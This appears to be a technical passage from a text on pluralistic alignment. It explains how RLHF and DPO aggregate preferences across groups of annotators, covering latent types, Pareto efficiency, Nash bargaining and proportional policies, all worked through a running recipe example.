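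A subgroup target is an average over fewer people. If the group's members disagree, someone must still choose how to weight them and what common unit to measure their preferences in, and a model fit to their pooled comparisons may still miss the group's average.

Latent types reduce disagreement within groups because they sort people by what they choose, but they also make it harder to say who the groups are. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a type that predicts choices well may not correspond to a stable value or a real community. They suggest checking whether the same types reappear when researchers resample the data, and whether the types predict answers to new questions better than simple descriptors do.

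Full personalisation is the limiting case, with one person per group. It removes disagreement between people within a group, although one person's preferences may still vary from day to day. It is difficult because each person provides little data. Even in Community Alignment, the median annotator made only 67 comparisons.

### When one response has to serve everyone

Separate policies are useful only if the assistant knows which one to apply. In the recipe example, it can't tell who is asking. Suppose it guesses the user's diet from earlier messages, suggests the stew or the rich vegetarian dish based on that guess, and is right 90% of the time for both groups. Meat-eaters then get an average utility of 2.7 and vegetarians get 2.3. Guessing gives higher average utility than the optional-meat dish if the guesses are right more than 62% of the time. At that accuracy, however, vegetarians would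 still get the stew in 38% of cases. The assistant could also ask users about their diet, but they would then have to answer an extra question.

Some responses have to serve several people. A family with both meat-eaters and vegetarians may want one dinner, and a landlord who asks for a notice to all tenants needs one text. In these cases, the assistant cannot give each person a different response, even if it knows everyone's preferences.

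The answer to a factual question, such as what cooking temperature is safe, should not depend on the user's group. A developer could adapt the tone or level of detail to the reader and keep the temperature fixed.

### How far a pooled reward is from a group's own

When a developer doesn't separate the groups, one reward model stands in for all of them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give a lower limit on the resulting error. Let $\phi_u^*$ be the reward parameters that describe group $u$'s choices and $\phi^*$ the parameters that describe the pooled choices. Their Lemma 1 says

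$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features that describe a response. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is:

$$\epsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

TV is the total variation distance between two groups' choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, it is the difference between the groups' chances of picking the first one. The lemma requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, so there must be some group $j$ such that $u$ differs from $j$ more than any other group does.

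The proof relies on the fact that the pooled choice probabilities $p^*$ are an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by share. The distance from $p^*$ to $p_j$ is therefore at most the weighted average of the groups' distances to $p_j$. Combining this with the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p^*)\;\ge\;\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\mathrm{TV}(p^*,p_j)\;\ge\;(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon.$$

A small change in the parameters can change the choice probabilities only a little, so a gap in probabilities implies a gap in parameters. This last step contributes the $4D$.

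In the recipe example, meat-eaters are 71.3 points more likely than vegetarians to pick the stew over the optional-meat dish. The pooled rate is about 50 points (0.7 × 71.3) from the vegetarians' rate, but only about 21 points (0.3 × 71.3) from the meat-eaters'. The vegetarians' rate is further from the pooled rate because they are the smaller group and have less weight in the average.

The lemma assumes that one set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which is usually impossible in a divided population. When the fit is imperfect, the guaranteed gap in choice probabilities shrinks by the size of the misfit. A gap in scores also does not always lead to a worse response. The pooled scores are wrong for the meat-eaters too, but the meat-eaters still get their favourite, the stew, when there is no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

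Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an experiment with film reviews, in which most simulated annotators preferred positive text and a minority preferred short text. After standard RLHF, the model wrote very positive sentences but did not follow the minority's preference for short text.

### What anonymous comparisons reveal about hidden groups

To avoid pooling labels across groups, a developer has to know or infer which group each label came from. A pooled win rate can't determine the groups' sizes and preferences, just as it can't identify average utility.

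According to *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, this problem persists whatever the sample size. In one of its simulations, two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes of a response. The pooled model's parameters were close to zero, as if nobody cared about any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, so a developer who checked only pooled predictions would have missed most of the error. The paper recommends that researchers disclose the composition of their groups and their estimates within each group. They should also quantify what the data leave unidentified and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture, according to the paper.

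The claim is too broad if the developer can assume exactly two groups, each following the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that unlimited comparisons determine the groups in that case, except for special parameter values that a random draw would almost never produce. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, adds that the result requires at least five items and comparisons between every pair.

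Four dishes are too few for two groups. There are seven unknowns: the share of one group and three utility differences for each group. Four dishes give only six win rates, so many different populations fit the same data, and even a developer who knew that the recipe population had two groups would need a fifth dish. Five dishes give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

The number of types in a real population isn't known in advance. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when the full distribution of preferences can be recovered from data without assuming a known number of types. They take utilities to be linear in known features, so that a vector $\theta$ describes each person's preferences. Suppose half of the population has the vector $\theta$ and the other half has $-\theta$. Because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$,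 each option in any comparison has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever $\theta$ is. If each person supplies only one comparison, the data from this polarised population have the same distribution as data from a population in which nobody has a preference.

The ambiguity also affects less extreme populations. If a tenth of the annotators are indifferent, replacing them with two equal camps that have opposite preferences would leave the pooled win rates unchanged. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice has hidden.

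A simple remedy is to let people choose their favourite of three responses instead of two. Suppose half of the population values three dishes at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half values them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison still splits evenly. But when people choose among all three, only 12% pick the middle dish, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Each half mostly picks its own favourite, and the stronger their preferences, the fewer people choose the middle dish.

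One such choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution if the number of people is unlimited, according to a theorem from econometrics that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to RLHF. The theorem assumes that utilities are linear, the features vary enough, the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails, and the responses a person sees do not depend on that person's preferences.

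They claim in their abstract that binary comparisons are insufficient with finite data per person, but they prove this only for one comparison per person. A second label from each person, which Shirali and colleagues use to correct DPO, would distinguish the polarised population from the indifferent one. Enough varied comparisons from one person can identify that person's whole vector, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is large for a realistic reward model.

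### Sorting annotators into types during training

Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation–maximisation (EM) to find latent types. EM is a standard method for data with hidden groups. It alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and fitting a model to each group. The combined method, EM-DPO, trains one policy for each of $K$ types.

The method starts from a rough clustering of the annotators and equal shares for the types. In the expectation step, it computes the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

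$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the type's share, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that policy $k$ implies for the annotator's $j$-th choice. For a choice between two responses, $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability used in DPO's likelihood.

Suppose the shares and preferences in the recipe example are already right. An annotator picks the optional-meat dish over the stew, which vegetarians do 98% of the time and meat-eaters 27% of the time. The probability that this annotator is a vegetarian then rises from 30% to 61%. If the annotator next picks the rich vegetarian dish over the optional-meat dish, the probability rises to 93%.

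In the maximisation step, each type's new share is the average of its probabilities over all annotators. Each policy then trains on everyone's labels, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to its type:

$$\max_{\pi_k}\;\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log P_k(c_{ij}).$$

The annotator's labels therefore have a weight of 0.93 for the vegetarian policy and 0.07 for the meat-eaters' policy. The two steps repeat, five times in the published experiments.

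One of these experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and annotators simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. EM-DPO predicted annotators' choices better than standard DPO for Britain (by 2.9 percentage points) and Pakistan (by 1.3), but worse for Indonesia (by 1.7) and Mexico (by 0.7). Its policies separated winning from losing answers by wider margins in all four countries.

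Another experiment tested the polarised case with three synthetic personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each simulated person made one choice. For the two opposed personalities, EM-DPO was 51.5% and 55.0% accurate when people chose between two options, and 58.4% accurate for both when they chose among three. Training with the true types known gave 76.0% and 77.3%. The third option helped, but a theorem that assumes an unlimited number of people gives little indication of how well an algorithm recovers types from a finite sample.

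Each group is scored on whichever policy suits it best, so these scores don't test whether an assistant could match a new user to the right policy. For users of unknown type, the researchers merge the policies into one that limits the largest loss any type suffers. The number of types is a practical choice. Four types did best in validation in both experiments, although the synthetic data contained only three personalities.

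Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Clustering only partly recovered the three groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Separate reward models still raised accuracy to 67.9%, from 46.9% for a single pooled model. Part of that gain may reflect a poor baseline, since the pooled model did worse than a coin toss.

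With real annotators, the gain almost disappeared. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. A single reward model identified the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three accuracies are close to chance, so this preliminary study gives little evidence for or against real types among the annotators.

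### What a small group costs in precision

Knowing every annotator's group solves the identification problem and leaves a sampling problem. Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent labels on one pair of responses and wants to know what share of people prefer the first. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 0.005 when preferences are nearly even. A subgroup that makes up 3% of the annotators supplies only 300 labels, and its standard error is about 0.029. The usual 95% margin grows from about 1 percentage point to nearly 6. If 53% of the subgroup prefer the first response, the developer can't be confident that a majority do.

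To reduce the subgroup's standard error to 0.005, the developer would need 10,000 labels from its members. With the same mix of annotators, that would take about 333,000 labels in total, so recruiting more people from the subgroup is much cheaper. If a few annotators supply most of the 300 labels, the true uncertainty is even larger, because the labels reflect those people's tastes. Splitting the subgroup further, say by age and religion, leaves fewer people in each group.

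The same difficulty arises with reward models, which have many more unknowns. When researchers fit a separate linear reward model to each group, the error bound grows with the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from that group.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Groups that disagree about dinner may still judge many things alike, such as whether the instructions are clear. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* uses this overlap by writing person $i$'s reward as

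$$r_i(y)=\langle\psi(y),\theta_i\rangle.$$

The function $\psi$ reduces a response to a short list of traits and is learned from everyone's comparisons. The vector $\theta_i$ records how much person $i$ values each trait. If the original description of a response has 4,000 features and $\psi$ keeps ten traits, each person adds ten unknowns instead of 4,000. When even ten are too many for the data, the paper's method groups people into clusters and learns one vector per cluster. Larger clusters make the estimates less noisy but lose more of the differences between members.

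*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies the idea to known groups. Each group's parameters are a weighted average of the columns of a shared matrix $B$, so $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where the weights in $w_u$ are non-negative and add up to one. The matrix and all the weights are fitted together. In the paper's analysis, the estimation error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the group's own data. But a group's weights can be estimated only from its own labels, so the method helps most when there are few weights to learn.

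The researchers first repeated the film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF*, which learns a separate reward model for each group. As the minority's share fell, the responses suited the minority less, and the method came near parity between the groups only when that share was about 20%. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, sharing a representation raised the win rate by up to 20% over the separate models. The advantage was clearest when the minority was small.

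Borrowing strength can introduce bias. Both papers assume that the shared traits can express every group's true preferences. Because the larger groups supply most of the data, the traits tend to be the ones that matter to those groups.

Suppose that 3% of users are dieters who like the salad (C) best, and that the shared model has two traits, which fit the meat-eaters and the vegetarians perfectly. The model must then represent the dieters' utilities as a weighted average of the other two groups' utilities. Depending on the weights, that average ranks the stew, the optional-meat dish or the rich vegetarian dish first, but never the salad. More labels from the dieters would not correct this unless the developer added a third trait. A separate reward model for the dieters would give a noisy estimate of their preferences, but it could reach the right answer as the data grew.

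Wu and Bodhwani also recommend partial pooling for small groups, which moves a group's estimate toward the others' when that group has little data. They ask researchers to state their pooling assumptions and to include questions where the groups agree, since a model that predicts differences on those questions has learned a stereotype.

### How often researchers test subgroup targets

An overall score can hide large errors within groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still predicts the overall rate of 50% exactly.

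One classification of 29 papers by whose judgments they tested models against has 38 entries, because some papers fell under more than one heading. Seventeen entries compared a model with the people of a country or region, 14 with a subgroup and seven with a population as a whole. A paper counted under subgroups only if it tested the model against the subgroup's own judgments, so using demographic labels in a prompt or to balance a sample did not qualify. The counts describe papers chosen by strict criteria, not the whole field, and don't show whether the subgroup samples were large enough. They mostly exclude work on latent types, because an inferred type need not correspond to any identifiable group of people.

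Of the 14 subgroup entries, nine tested whether a model could follow a group's perspective when asked, and five tested whether it reproduced how often the group's members gave each answer. Matching a group's answer frequencies differs from maximising its utility. If the Bradley–Terry formula extends to four options in the usual way, vegetarians would choose the rich vegetarian dish 84% of the time and the salad 11% of the time. A model that matched these frequencies would do well on the second kind of test, but it would give vegetarians a lower average utility than one that always served them the rich vegetarian dish.

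## Pareto-efficient compromises

A developer with a separate target for each group still has to choose a compromise when one policy must serve both. Some compromises leave both groups worse off than another available option would. For example, a coin toss between the stew (A) and the rich vegetarian dish (D) gives meat-eaters an expected utility of 1.5 and vegetarians −0.5, while the optional-meat dish (B) gives meat-eaters 2 and vegetarians 0.

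The coin toss is therefore not Pareto-efficient, since another available policy is better for someone and worse for nobody. A developer can see this without weighing one group against the other, by comparing each group's utility under the two policies. The groups' utilities therefore don't need a common zero or unit. The developer does need to know who made each comparison, because anonymous win rates can't separate noise from disagreement.

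The test also rules out very few policies. A policy that always serves the stew passes even though it gives the vegetarians −4, because any change would make the meat-eaters worse off. A policy that always serves D also passes, so the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

### People and criteria

Much of the language-model research that uses the word "Pareto" concerns trade-offs between criteria rather than between people. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), for example, studies trade-offs between helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In this literature a policy is efficient if no other policy scores higher on one criterion without scoring lower on another.

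A policy can be Pareto-efficient across criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and still be worse for everyone than some alternative, which makes it Pareto-inefficient across people. For example, an assistant that refuses every request may be so harmless that any more helpful assistant would be less harmless. But if every user cares a lot about helpfulness, they may all prefer an assistant that answers requests and takes a small risk.

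The same mathematics applies whether the weights are on qualities of a response or on groups of people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle, such as being less toxic, as a voter. But a weight on harmlessness measures how much a quality of the response matters, while a weight on vegetarians measures how much a group of people matters.

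Hollender and Kraiczy's approach usually involves only a few voters. They note that with many people, unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes unlikely, so Pareto efficiency rules out less.

### Single dishes and mixtures

Meat-eaters and vegetarians rank the four dishes in opposite orders, so no dish is better than another for both groups. If the assistant must always serve the same dish, all four choices are efficient, including the salad (C).

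The salad is no longer Pareto-efficient once the assistant may choose at random. A policy that serves B 60% of the time and D 40% of the time gives meat-eaters 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 and vegetarians 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while the salad gives each group 1.0.

The efficient policies are A, B and D on their own, mixtures of A and B, and mixtures of B and D. Any policy that sometimes serves the salad could serve the 60–40 mixture instead. Any policy that sometimes serves A and sometimes D could replace equal amounts of both with B.

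This list depends on which groups the developer distinguishes. If a few users are dieters who like salad best, always serving salad becomes efficient again, because every other policy would make the dieters worse off.

### Every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

When mixtures are available, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the groups' utilities. Write $u_g(\pi)$ for the expected utility of group $g$ under policy $\pi$. The claim is that for any efficient policy $\pi^*$ there are weights $\lambda_g\ge 0$, adding up to one, such that

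$$\sum_g\lambda_g\,u_g(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\sum_g\lambda_g\,u_g(\pi)\qquad\text{for every available policy }\pi.$$

To prove it, let $U$ be the set of all utility vectors $(u_1(\pi),u_2(\pi),\dots)$ that some policy achieves. Mixing two policies mixes their utility vectors in the same proportions, so $U$ contains the line segment between any two of its points and is therefore convex. Let $v$ be the efficient policy's utility vector, and let $Q$ be the set of vectors that are higher than $v$ for every group. $Q$ is also convex, and it shares no point with $U$, because such a point would be the utility vector of a policy that every group prefers to the efficient one.

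Because $U$ and $Q$ are convex and do not overlap, the separating hyperplane theorem gives weights $\lambda$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that the weighted sum of utilities is at most $c$ everywhere in $U$ and at least $c$ everywhere in $Q$. No weight can be negative, because $Q$ contains vectors with arbitrarily high utility for any one group, and a negative weight on that group would push the sum below $c$.

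$Q$ also contains vectors arbitrarily close to $v$, so the weighted sum at $v$ is at least $c$. But $v$ belongs to $U$, so the sum is also at most $c$. The sum at $v$ therefore equals $c$, and no policy has a higher one. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to one without changing which policies maximize the sum.

The converse holds when all the weights are positive. Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that maximises such a sum must be efficient, since any change that helped someone without hurting anyone else would raise the sum. If a group's weight is zero, the policy may leave room for improvements that would help that group without hurting anyone else.

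In the recipe example, the best dish changes at the same weights as before, 60% and 80%, and mixtures tie for first only at those two weights:

| Meat-eaters' weight | Policy with the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | D |
| Exactly 60% | D, B or any mixture of them |
| Between 60% and 80% | B |
| Exactly 80% | B, A or any mixture of them |
| Above 80% | A |

The salad does not maximise the weighted sum under any weights, because its sum is always 1 and the best of the other dishes never scores below 1.2. The theorem would therefore fail if the assistant could serve only one dish, because the salad would then be efficient.

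Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this result gives no moral reason to add up utilities. A developer could choose an efficient policy by bargaining or by a vote, and that policy would still maximize some weighted sum of utilities.

### One dinner or a hundred

The 60–40 mixture is better than the salad in expectation, but someone who asks for one recipe gets one dish. A meat-eater has a 40% chance of getting D and a vegetarian has a 60% chance of getting B, and in each case the dish is worth 0 to them. Across the 70–30 population, 46% of users get a dish they like less than the salad.

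But if utilities add up across dinners, about 97% of meat-eaters and 91% of vegetarians who ask 100 times will do better under the mixture than if they had eaten salad every time. The case for mixtures is therefore stronger for everyday requests than for one-time advice, such as whether to accept a job.

People might reasonably prefer the salad even before the draw, because Bradley–Terry utilities don't necessarily describe how someone feels about gambles. Suppose meat-eaters would need at least a 75% chance of B to give up a guaranteed salad, instead of the 50% that the table implies, and vegetarians would need at least a 50% chance of D. Then no mixture of B and D satisfies both groups, so the argument against the salad fails.

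*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which half the population values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle response gives everyone a utility of 0.5. A coin toss between the other two also gives everyone 0.5 in expectation, but half the people get nothing whichever way it lands. Efficiency, as defined here, does not distinguish between the two options.

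Zhong and colleagues use a different test, ex-post efficiency, which checks the individual responses a policy may draw. A policy fails if it often gives a response when another is at least as good for everyone. The coin toss between A and D passes because no single dish is better than either of them for both groups. But B is better than the coin toss, so checking responses one at a time can miss inefficiency in the policy as a whole.

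### Tracing the efficient policies

A developer who wants to see the options before choosing can vary the weights and train a policy for each setting. In the recipe example, moving the meat-eaters' weight from 59% to 61% switches the best policy abruptly from always D to always B, skipping all the mixtures in between. The penalty for leaving the reference model smooths the change. At a weight of 60%, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives the four dishes equal probability, the best policy serves B and D 47% of the time each, and the salad 6% of the time.

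Training a separate model for every set of weights takes a lot of compute, so several methods train one expert model per criterion and combine them afterwards. Lee and colleagues review two of these methods. Rewarded Soups averages the experts' parameters in the proportions the user requests. Multi-Objective Decoding keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions for each next word, so every expert has to run throughout generation.

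Applied to groups of people, the way of combining matters a great deal. With a small $\beta$, the meat-eaters' expert nearly always serves A and the vegetarians' expert nearly always serves D. Choosing one of the two experts at random produces a mixture of A and D, which is inefficient. Multiplying the experts' probabilities works much better. Each expert has the form $\pi_g(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u_g(y)/\beta}$, so

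$$\prod_g \pi_g(y)^{\lambda_g}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g\lambda_g u_g(y)\Big).$$

The product on the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum. With $\beta=1$ and population weights, this combined policy serves B, a compromise that neither expert favours, 35% of the time, while the meat-eaters' expert serves it 24% of the time and the vegetarians' expert 4%. The formula is exact for whole responses, but Multi-Objective Decoding works word by word and only approximates it. Averaging parameters has no comparable formula and relies on the model's behaviour changing roughly linearly between the experts.

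MAESTRO, a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, trains a single model for all weights. The prompt states the weights, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning uses the corresponding weighted sum of rewards. Choosing which weights to train on is difficult because the best choice depends on the objectives. In their tests, concentrating on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness against helpfulness but gave poor results for humour against helpfulness, which needed training near the extremes. MAESTRO therefore shifts training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst.

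The tests used two datasets about helpful and harmless dialogue and a summarisation task, with up to three criteria. The method achieved the best set of trade-offs on most tasks, with the largest gains at weights where models trained on a fixed selection did poorly. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any competing method and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each set of weights. A developer could replace the criteria with groups of people, but would still have to decide which weights to put in the prompt.

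### Nash bargaining

The economist John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one point from the efficient set. It compares each group's utility with a fallback, which is what the group gets if there is no agreement, and maximises the product of the gains. Suppose everyone values getting no recipe at 0, and each group's gain has an exponent equal to its population share. Only mixtures of B and D leave both groups above the fallback, so the rule chooses D's share $t$ to maximise

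$$(2-2t)^{0.7}\,(3t)^{0.3}.$$

The maximum is at $t=0.3$, where the policy serves B 70% of the time and D 30% of the time. The vegetarians then get a utility of 0.9 and the other users get 1.4. Always serving B would raise average utility across all users from 1.25 to 1.4 but leave the vegetarians with nothing. Because the rule multiplies gains, it needs no common unit of utility.

It depends heavily on the fallback, however:

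| Fallback | B | D | Meat-eaters | Vegetarians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No recipe, worth 0 to both groups | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| The salad | 62% | 38% | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| A dish picked at random | 92.5% | 7.5% | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| An outcome worth −5 to both groups | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A random dish is worth 1.5 to meat-eaters and 0 to vegetarians, so the meat-eaters start from a stronger position and give up less. When the fallback is very bad for everyone, both groups gain a lot from any agreement, and the rule approaches maximizing average utility.

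That last case matters for the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, which adds a constant to every reward to keep all values positive. Adding a constant that large amounts to choosing a low fallback. We can't tell from comparisons whether the constant is right, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

### What the data can guarantee

The discussion so far has assumed that the utilities are known. Zhong and colleagues study how close a developer can get to the Nash solution when each party's rewards must be estimated from a fixed set of comparisons. A party can be one person or a group, and each comparison is labeled with the party that made it. All parties count equally.

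Their method fits the parties' rewards together, assuming that a few shared traits of a response explain what everyone values. It then finds other rewards that are plausible given the data, and scores each candidate policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable of them. This discourages the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because few people compared the responses it gives.

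With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy falls short of the best Nash welfare by no more than a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of features that describe a response, and $r$ the number of shared traits. $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons contain little information about the responses the best policy would give. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The number of features matters less when there are more parties, because all the parties' comparisons help to estimate the shared traits. The same bound holds for average utility and for max-min, with $C^*$ calculated for the best policy under each.

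Zhong and colleagues also prove approximate efficiency, meaning that no alternative leaves every party at least as well off while raising some party's value by more than a small percentage. The bound on that percentage is $M$ times the expression above, so it can be loose when there are many parties. The percentage also applies to a value that includes the added constant. If the constant is 5, a 10% improvement on the salad equals 0.6 on the original scale, more than half of the salad's utility.

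Both guarantees cover only policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. Among these policies, choosing the salad is Pareto-efficient if the recipe request is the only prompt. The restriction matters less when there are many similar prompts, because a policy can choose B for six out of ten and D for the other four.

In a simulation with 24 parties split evenly into three clusters, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than a single pooled reward did at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The pooled reward stayed well short even with the most data, and giving every party equal weight did not close the gap. The simulated parties shared traits exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment does not test how the method performs when real people don't fit that assumption.

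### When a fitted reward overrules everyone

A simpler requirement is that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model itself should give the preferred response a higher score. A pooled fit that can give each response any score meets this requirement because it ranks responses by Borda score. In practice, a reward model must score unseen responses, so it calculates scores from their features.

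*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, and assumes that each person's preferences also have this form. It proves that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a wide range of similar losses, can violate a unanimous preference, even when everyone's complete ranking of the responses is available.

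In a version of their example, three responses have values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) on two features. Two thirds of people like both features, especially the second, and rank the responses in that order. The other third dislike the first feature and rank them in reverse. The fitted scores are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. These are evenly spaced, as are the responses' values on the first feature, so that feature alone can reproduce them and the second gets no weight.

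We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of the last one scores slightly lower on the first feature and slightly higher on the second. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. But the fit still puts nearly all its weight on the first feature, so it ranks the original higher.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain why the unanimous comparison has so little influence. A large score difference adds a lot to the loss whenever part of the population disagrees with it, so disagreement about the other comparisons keeps the fitted weights small. Putting two nearly identical responses in the wrong order adds very little to the loss, so the effectively limited weight goes to comparisons between responses that are far apart.

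A more flexible reward model does not always prevent the violation. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with bounded parameters. Their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often real reward models rank a response above one that everyone prefers.

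Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under further assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the compared responses differ by equal amounts and equally often in every direction. Real comparisons are unlikely to be this regular, but a developer could reweight them to bring them closer to this condition.

Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. From the responses that a linear reward can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, they choose the one that wins the most majority contests. They then fill each remaining place in turn in the same way. The resulting ranking respects unanimity. It also matches the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can, a property they call pairwise majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes their linear model to examine what is lost by imposing both requirements.

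A policy can respect every unanimous preference between responses and still be inefficient. In the recipe example, the two groups do not agree on any pair of dishes, so no ranking can violate a unanimous preference, even one that puts the salad first.

### Serving each group in proportion to its size

In social choice theory, a random dictatorship picks a person at random and serves that person's favourite, so each group's favourite is served in proportion to the group's size. In the recipe example, it serves A 70% of the time and D 30% of the time, which gives meat-eaters a utility of 2.1 and vegetarians −1.9. Serving B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time also gives meat-eaters 2.1 but raises vegetarians to −0.4, so the random dictatorship is Pareto-inefficient.

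The loss arises because the procedure uses only first choices. B never appears because it is nobody's favourite, although both groups would accept some B in exchange for less of A and D.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, nevertheless defend proportional policies. When 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, standard RLHF without a penalty always gives the first. If two people in a hundred change their minds, it always gives the second. They want a policy that reflects the near-tie, and they propose four axioms:

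- Monotonicity: a response never becomes less likely because people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours the preferred one.
- Population-proportional alignment: each group's favourite gets at least some stated fraction of its proportional share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a limit that depends on a group's size caps how likely the group can make its favourite by misreporting.

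Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms, which shows that the Pareto axiom is much weaker than efficiency between policies. But a developer who has only pairwise comparisons cannot implement random dictatorship, because populations with different shares of first choices can produce the same pairwise win rates.

The comparisons do put a ceiling on those shares. If 30% of people prefer B to A, at most 30% can have B as their favourite. Kim and colleagues take each response's lowest win rate against any alternative as its ceiling and serve responses in proportion to their ceilings. If people in the recipe example choose without noise, the ceilings are 70% for the stew and 30% for each of the other dishes. Dividing each ceiling by their total of 160% gives a policy that serves the stew 44% of the time and each of the others 19% of the time. Each group's favourite gets 62.5% of its proportional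 share. Expected utilities are 1.9 for meat-eaters and −1.0 for vegetarians, so both groups would do better if the assistant always served B.

With $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee groups more than $2/M$ of their proportional share in every population, which is a tenth when there are 20 responses. Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. The stew beats every other dish in a majority vote, so a rule that always picks such a winner never serves the vegetarians' favourite.

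Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the method gradually from proportional shares towards a single winner. They tested it with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films chosen by standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but at least one group's favourite had no chance of being chosen. At the most proportional setting, the chosen films won only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the gains in proportionality over DPO were smaller. When groups wanted different styles of answer, the worst-served group's share rose from 38% to 50% of the proportional amount. When they wanted different levels of expertise, it rose only from 13% to 14%. The researchers used another language model to label the comparisons and classify the answers, which may have blurred the differences.

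### Incentives to misreport

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that annotators may label strategically if they expect to benefit. Rules that depend on the strength of people's preferences give them a reason to exaggerate. Under average utility, the vegetarians could act as if D were worth 5 to them instead of 3. D's average would rise to 1.5, above B's 1.4, and the assistant would serve them D. They would only need to pick D over B 99% of the time instead of 95%.

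Under Nash bargaining, a group can gain from a different lie. If the vegetarians claim that B is worth −0.5 to them, the rule raises D's share from 30% to 40% to keep them above the fallback. Their true utility rises from 0.9 to 1.2, and the meat-eaters' falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

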